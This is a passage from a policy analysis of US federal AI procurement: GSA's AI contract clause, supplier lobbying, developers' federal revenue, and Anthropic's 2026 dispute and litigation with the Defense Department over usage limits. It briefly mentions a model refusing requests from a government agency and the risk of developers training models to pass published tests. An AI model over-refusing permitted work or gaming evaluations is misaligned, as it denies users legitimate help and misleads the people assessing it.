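The contractor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that significantly weakens the model's guardrails or behavioral limits. The same duty covers changes that increase bias or make the model less accurate. In the June draft, the notice had to explain the purpose of the change, how the supplier had evaluated it and any new risks it had found.

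Suppliers objected to how this duty was written, not to the government learning about weaker guardrails. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement pointed out that a reseller may not know what a developer has changed, and asked GSA to limit the notice to facts the contractor knew or could reasonably discover. TechNet thought the notice rules as a whole treated AI as a fixed product, even though providers update it constantly. It also complained that the March draft did not define a "material" change.

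The first objection hardly applies to a frontier developer that sells directly to an agency, because it knows what it changed. The second does apply, since a developer might loosen a filter that blocks too many harmless medical questions and then have to decide whether it has materially weakened the guardrails. But the developer would only have to notify the agency, not get its approval, so the spillover cost should be very low.

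The government also kept the right to run automated tests of a model's safety, bias and truthfulness. Under the March draft, it could use its own benchmarks without disclosing them. TechNet feared that suppliers would have to fix supposed faults without knowing what standard they had failed. In July the Business Software Alliance asked GSA to use widely available tests instead. Keeping some tests secret can be justified, since a developer could train a model to pass a published one, but it is harder to justify when the government can end a contract over a vague quality such as ideological neutrality.

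The government's right to suspend a model became stronger during the negotiations. The June draft let the government stop using an LLM until the contractor had dealt with performance problems, while the final text lets it stop at any time. GSA evidently did not weaken every term in response to industry pressure. The right covers only the government's own use of the model, though.

Suppliers objected least to the deadline for reporting incidents. TechNet called the March draft's 72-hour limit workable and asked GSA to keep it, partly because defense contractors already followed a similar rule. In August, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement accepted reporting in principle but wanted one report to satisfy several agencies. It also pointed out that the June draft defined an incident as a general cybersecurity event. An AI model that gave dangerous advice or took an unauthorized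 action might therefore not trigger a report unless there was also a security breach.

EFF (2026) and other civil liberties groups argued that the March ban on refusals would make AI tools less safe by requiring answers regardless of the risk. They also predicted that it would deter "responsible companies" from working with the government at all. Nextgov/FCW reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation had similar fears about the license for any lawful use. These groups wanted stronger safeguards, yet they too argued that contract terms could drive suppliers away. A developer with strict rules on how customers may use its models might sign a contract that required incident reports and safety tests, but refuse one that made it abandon its usage rules.

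### Bargaining and threats to leave

Between March and September, the companies responded mainly by negotiating. They had a good deal of success, and the largest changes to the clause match requests in their comments. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) also reported that the final language included changes industry groups had requested.

Industry did not get everything it asked for. The final clause excludes AI that contractors use only internally, but it expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, although the Business Software Alliance had wanted a broader exception for commercial software. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule entirely, but GSA revised the clause instead.

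Several commenters warned that the clause would lead fewer companies to sell to the government. TechNet thought emerging AI companies were the most likely to stay away, because they were the least able to depart from their standard terms. This is plausible, since fixed compliance costs are a larger burden for smaller companies, but TechNet gave no example of a company that had decided to leave.

Other warnings were about leaving GSA's contracts rather than the federal market. Companies told GSA in August that they might have to seek government work elsewhere, according to Will. The Business Software Alliance said companies would have to choose between doing research on foreign models, which they use for comparison and safety testing, and selling on the Schedule. It asked GSA to exempt this research.

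A company that leaves the Schedule can still sell to agencies through their own contracts, or to the Defense Department under an other transaction agreement. Switching would let the company avoid the clause and would inconvenience agencies that like ordering through GSA, but the clause would not have deterred the company from selling to the government. A drop in AI products on the Schedule could therefore come from companies changing contracts rather than leaving the government market, and any later count of departures would have to separate the two.

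The threat may nevertheless have influenced GSA, which sets up contracts for others to use and so has reason to worry if sellers and buyers go elsewhere. But the comments are not enough to tell how much the threat mattered, because other groups wanted some of the same changes. Civil liberties groups also opposed the neutrality principles, and the definition of sensitive information about government use resembles a test that Tillipman had proposed at the July session. The administration itself wanted agencies to adopt commercial AI quickly.

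It is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI filed their own comments on the clause, and their decisions cannot be inferred from the trade groups' complaints. OpenAI belongs to the Business Software Alliance, but that group has more than 40 members, and its request to limit the clause to LLM developers would have left companies like OpenAI with most of the duties. OpenAI and Google also signed a July letter with more than 230 companies defending open-weight models. Nvidia cited that letter in its comments, but the letter was about open models generally.

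### After October 19

By early December the clause had been mandatory for less than seven weeks. GSA had planned to include it in the Schedule update set for November 6, so many existing sellers had had a month or less to consider it, and some may not have had to decide yet.

It is not yet clear whether any supplier has declined the clause since it became mandatory. In the first days after GSA issued it, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, welcomed many improvements but told Will that parts of the text "could hamper technology companies from participating." Microsoft declined to comment, and Palantir and Nvidia did not respond. Their silence is poor evidence of whether they will accept the clause, since a company that doesn't comment could be preparing to leave, reviewing the text with its lawyers, or satisfied with it.

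A new agreement soon after the deadline is equally hard to interpret. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) reported on October 23 that a Maryland AI company would offer agencies discounted software through OneGov, GSA's program for government-wide deals with technology companies. The agreement shows that at least one small AI firm still wanted to sell through GSA that month. But it came only four days after the clause became mandatory, and it isn't clear whether it contains the clause.

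The case therefore offers limited evidence on premise 3, that suppliers respond to costly clauses by staying away. Companies and their associations complained about the burdensome draft, proposed new wording and won much of what they wanted. No supplier is known to have left before this negotiation. Firms that value the government market would be expected to negotiate first, but firms that do not value it would have had little reason to comment.

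The negotiation also meant that no supplier had to accept or reject the March license, the June duty to ensure neutrality or unlimited liability for decommissioning. Their decisions would have been the most informative evidence. If every AI company now signs the final clause, its critics can still argue that the original would have driven companies out, and they may be right. If some companies refuse, they may be objecting to the precedence rule or the limits on foreign AI rather than to the notice of weakened guardrails.

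The suppliers' comments are better evidence on premise 5 than the number of departures will be for some time. Suppliers objected much more fundamentally to the terms on ownership, neutrality and responsibility for other companies' models than to incident reports. Their complaints about guardrail notices and government tests were mostly about how those terms would work. This is some evidence that modest reporting and testing duties would not by themselves make large developers leave. It is not evidence about safety frameworks, independent audits or government approval before release, because the clause requires none of them.

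A better test would follow companies that sold AI through GSA before October and record whether each accepted the clause, moved its sales to another contract or stopped selling to the government. Researchers would also need to ask the companies that left which term made them leave. They should study small resellers separately from frontier developers, because a reseller may leave when its model provider refuses to cooperate, even if that provider is willing to sign the same clause directly with GSA.

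## What frontier developers stand to gain from federal work and when they refuse it

GSA rewrote its clause before any AI company had to accept or reject the harshest version. The Defense Department was less flexible. In February 2026 it gave Anthropic a deadline to accept one contract term, and the company refused. The refusal's value as evidence about deterrence depends partly on how much Anthropic had to lose. Frontier developers have probably made little profit from federal work so far, and the strategic benefit is hard to measure.

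### The 2025 defense awards

In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (Breaking Defense, 2025). The ceiling is the most the department may spend on each award. At signing it committed $1,999,998 to Anthropic, according to the award notice on HigherGov, the same amount it had committed to OpenAI a month earlier.

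According to HigherGov's record, last changed on March 31, 2026, the department extended OpenAI's agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its value by only one dollar. The company's smaller agreement with U.S. Cyber Command, for training on AI platforms, committed more money, at $3.5 million.

These sums are tiny compared with the companies' other income. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached $10 billion in June 2025, up from $5.5 billion six months before, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*. The full $200 million, if the department had spent it within a year, would have equaled 2% of that revenue, and the amount committed at signing equaled 0.02%. The same ceiling is an even smaller share of revenue for Google, whose parent company takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

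Award notices leave out sales through other companies, which may be worth more than the awards. The military widely uses Claude, Anthropic's family of models, because Anthropic agreed to connect it to Palantir's systems, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reported that xAI announced its defense award alongside an arrangement that let every federal agency buy its products.

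The largest public estimate comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the department. The company feared that losing all business with federal agencies and defense contractors would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars," according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Even $2 billion would be ten times the ceiling of its defense agreement. But the estimate includes what defense contractors spend on Claude for work unrelated to the government, so it doesn't measure federal revenue alone. Anthropic also said that "hundreds of millions of dollars" were at risk in the near term, Fortune (2026) reported. The company had a reason to stress its losses because it was asking for an injunction, though the government did not rebut the estimate.

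### A dollar per agency

Civilian agencies paid even less. Under GSA's OneGov program, each agency could use ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1, according to GSA (2025). A similar offer made Claude available to all three branches of government for $1, and Google's Gemini cost agencies $0.47. ChatGPT Enterprise had previously cost the government $191 per user per year, a GSA spokesperson said in Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. At that price, an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 a year instead of $1.

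By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders through OneGov that made AI available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). GSA put the savings from its AI agreements at about $1.4 billion. The suppliers probably gave up less than that, because agencies would have bought fewer subscriptions at full price. But the suppliers still had to pay for the computing, and a dollar from each agency would not have covered it.

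The three offers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. OpenAI's replacement gives agencies 50% off usage charges, with no minimum order. It also drops a standard fee of $15 per user per month and runs through 2028, MeriTalk reported. OpenAI will now earn more when agencies use its models more, but it will profit only if serving them costs less than half of what it normally charges.

The new agreement also includes GSA's AI terms and conditions. GSA did not specify which version, and it announced the deal before its new AI clause became mandatory. Still, a frontier developer agreed to government-unique AI terms while giving the government a large discount. It is less clear what replaced the Google and Anthropic offers. Google's reseller had told agencies they would have to renew at a per-user price, and GSA invited other AI companies to make deals like OpenAI's.

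### Why a developer would sell at a loss

A company that sells at a nominal price is probably counting on later sales. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that serving one agency costs a developer $2 million in the first year, and the developer thinks it has a one-in-four chance of keeping the agency as a paying customer. Accepting the early loss makes sense if that customer would bring in more than $8 million in later profit.

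Staff habits make agencies more likely to keep a developer's software. Tillipman told a webinar that most people keep using whatever software they have because switching is a pain, FedScoop reported. She said leaving would also mean "unwinding months of institutional dependency." She warned that agencies would lose bargaining power once the discounts ended and advised them to secure good terms before then. If she is right, developers should be most willing to accept safety conditions while they are still trying to win federal customers.

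Security approvals are another investment. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Defense Department gave it a Top Secret facility clearance, which let it support classified projects. In June 2025 Claude also received the highest levels of federal cloud certification for unclassified work. A rival without these approvals cannot easily replace Anthropic. But Anthropic had already paid for them by 2026, so it should have weighed only the future sales it would lose by leaving.

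Developers may also hope for influence and a better reputation. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) presents the company's offer of ChatGPT "at essentially no cost" as support for the administration's AI plans. No company has published a value for these benefits. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts after the government turned against it, which is some evidence that private buyers care what the government thinks of a supplier.

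The nominal prices suggest that paperwork alone is unlikely to drive these companies away, since they accepted almost no revenue and still paid for clearances, certifications and computing. But a developer that earns nearly all its revenue elsewhere can also give up federal sales without much immediate harm, if losing those sales is the only consequence.

### The two limits Anthropic would not drop

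Intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Defense Department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic had relaxed its usual rules for these customers. By January 2026 they could use Claude for purposes including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the rules had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

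In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools. The department told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff to put an "any lawful use" term into every department contract for AI services.

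Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a limit on lethal autonomous warfare because he did not think Claude was reliable enough for it, and a mistake could be grave. He argued that surveillance needed a limit because AI made possible things that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law was not enough. The government rejected any restrictions, citing national security (Metz, 2026, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*).

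Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies, and he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. On February 26 Amodei wrote publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions.

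At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." He announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense.

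The formal designation, which Hegseth signed on March 3, was narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that it covered customers' use of Claude only when that use was a direct part of their contracts with the department. Negotiations continued, and on March 4 the department's negotiator emailed Amodei that "we are very close here." The two sides did not reach an agreement, and Anthropic sued on March 9.

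### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the department used two laws. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's actions. On April 8, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the needs of a military at war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the April decision a victory for military readiness and wrote that "our military needs full access to Anthropic’s models" if the military builds them into sensitive systems, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026).

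On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for protected speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary." The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin objected to the wider ban and the designation but did not question the department's right to buy from someone else.

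On September 25, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law before it covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person," a broader definition than the one in the California case. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had ample support for seeing a risk. The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas.

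The judges interpreted some of the same facts differently. Lin found that in the one known case of Claude refusing requests, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to the overseas use. Lin also noted that Anthropic could neither see how the military used a deployed model nor shut it down, so the two prohibitions worked only as contract terms.

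They also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin concluded that the government was retaliating for public criticism, while Katsas concluded that the department acted because Anthropic refused "a contract term that the Department deemed essential." For the deterrence argument, Katsas's reading is more troubling for suppliers, because it means a company that refuses a term could in some cases lose its subcontracts as well as the contract under negotiation.

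On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive. The request appeared to be undecided then.

### What the other developers accepted

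OpenAI argued that its Pentagon agreement, which lets it build its own safety protections, was safer than Anthropic's terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. In an internal memo that became public, Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater." Both companies had a commercial interest in this argument because they compete for the same customers.

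xAI made its own deal to put Grok, its chatbot, on classified systems. The department later announced agreements with seven companies for its classified networks while it was still fighting Anthropic in court, according to MLex's *US DoD enters agreements with frontier AI companies amid Anthropic fight*. Nolan, in *The Pentagon Skipped Anthropic. Seven Other AI Companies Got the Contracts*, names OpenAI, Google and SpaceX among the seven.

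| Developer | 2025 defense award | 2025 OneGov price | Known position on classified military use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to $200 million | $1 | Accepted most lawful uses but kept two prohibitions |
| OpenAI | Up to $200 million | $1 per agency | Signed, with its own safety protections |
| Google | Up to $200 million | $0.47 per agency | Reportedly signed, details unclear |
| xAI | Up to $200 million | Unclear | Signed, details unclear |

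Hegseth's January memo required the "any lawful use" term in every new AI contract, so the companies that signed probably accepted it in some form, though their other terms may differ. A company can agree to all lawful uses and still control which model it supplies, where the model runs and what its filters block. OpenAI's safety protections seem to work this way. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's 2025 defense agreement had gone further and required the department to follow the company's usage policies.

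The department therefore lost or expelled one of its four leading AI suppliers over this term and kept the other three. As with the Texas banks, a term's effect evidently depends on the supplier as well as the wording.

### What the refusal shows about safety conditions

Anthropic's refusal nearly fits the definition of deterrence. The company gave up business because of a contract term, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic knew when it refused that Hegseth had threatened to cut it off from much more than one contract. But it wanted to keep selling on its existing terms, and the government decided to exclude it from everything else.

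The cost of compliance, the usual explanation for deterrence, also explains this case poorly. The "any lawful use" term required no new accounting system, certification or report, and Anthropic had already met much more expensive requirements without leaving. Segregating its government business would not have solved the problem either, because Anthropic objected to what the military might do with Claude Gov, which was already a separate set of models. In court, the company argued that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded."

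No compliance study includes such a cost. It might include the loss of employees or customers who chose Anthropic for its principles, which would count as a spillover cost, and the harm the company thought its product could do. A developer can therefore refuse a term that costs almost nothing to carry out, so agencies cannot use compliance costs alone to judge the risk of deterrence.

The disputed term was also the opposite of a safety condition, because it called for Anthropic to remove limits. Amodei objected partly because he thought the model was not safe enough for one of the uses, autonomous weapons. A condition requiring proof of Claude's reliability before the military put it in one would have addressed that concern.

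The court record contains some evidence that Anthropic accepts testing. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department and outside cloud companies tested a new Claude model's security and evaluated its answers before the department approved it for use. Anthropic did not run or supervise these evaluations. The company also has a voluntary testing agreement with the Commerce Department, and it never required the military to drop such tests as a condition of sale.

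That doesn't prove that Anthropic would accept every safety condition. It might refuse to hand over model weights or to let an agency order a model off the market. Anthropic has also tied its identity to limits on AI use more publicly than the other three companies have, so its behavior is a poor guide to theirs. Google or xAI might sign a broad license without objection and then resist an outside audit.

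### Fear of retaliation

Some of the reaction to the Anthropic dispute supports a different theory, that suppliers now have more to fear from a dispute with the government than from its contract clauses. A supplier that refuses a term now has to consider both the federal business it would lose and what else the government might do in response.

The hypothetical large firm from earlier shows how large that risk could be. It makes $39.4 million a year from federal work and has $20 billion in commercial revenue. If a dispute cost it $2 billion in commercial sales, it would lose $400 million in profit at its 20% margin. A yearly chance of just under 10% of such a dispute would cancel everything the firm gains from federal work. At a 1% chance, the expected cost is $4 million a year, which the firm could accept but which is more than six times its $0.6 million compliance bill.

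Trade associations say their members feel this risk. In a brief that Lin quoted, several associations of government contractors described terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and fear that their members could face similar action without "findings or process." CCIA, a computer and communications industry group that had supported Anthropic in the case, criticized the appeals ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors less certain where they stand. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

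This evidence consists of statements by groups that wanted Anthropic to win, so it has the same weakness as suppliers' complaints about clauses. Changes in customers' behavior are more direct evidence. One Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Before Lin's March injunction, many defense contractors had begun looking for ways to stop relying on Claude. But these companies were moving away from Anthropic to keep their government business.

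Frontier developers' behavior so far does not suggest that fear is keeping them out of federal work. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon on the day of the break and later renewed its civilian deal. The agreements with seven companies came during the litigation. Anthropic kept working with the government after it sued. In April it discussed its new Mythos model with senior White House officials, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model.

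Fear of retaliation could still keep companies from entering the federal market, and those companies would leave no record. A startup with strict rules on how customers may use its technology might decide that never selling to the military is safer than risking a public fight over those rules. An established supplier may sign terms it would otherwise reject if refusing them could damage its commercial business. Such suppliers could look more cooperative than they are, and a developer that accepts a safety condition under this pressure may find the condition burdensome.
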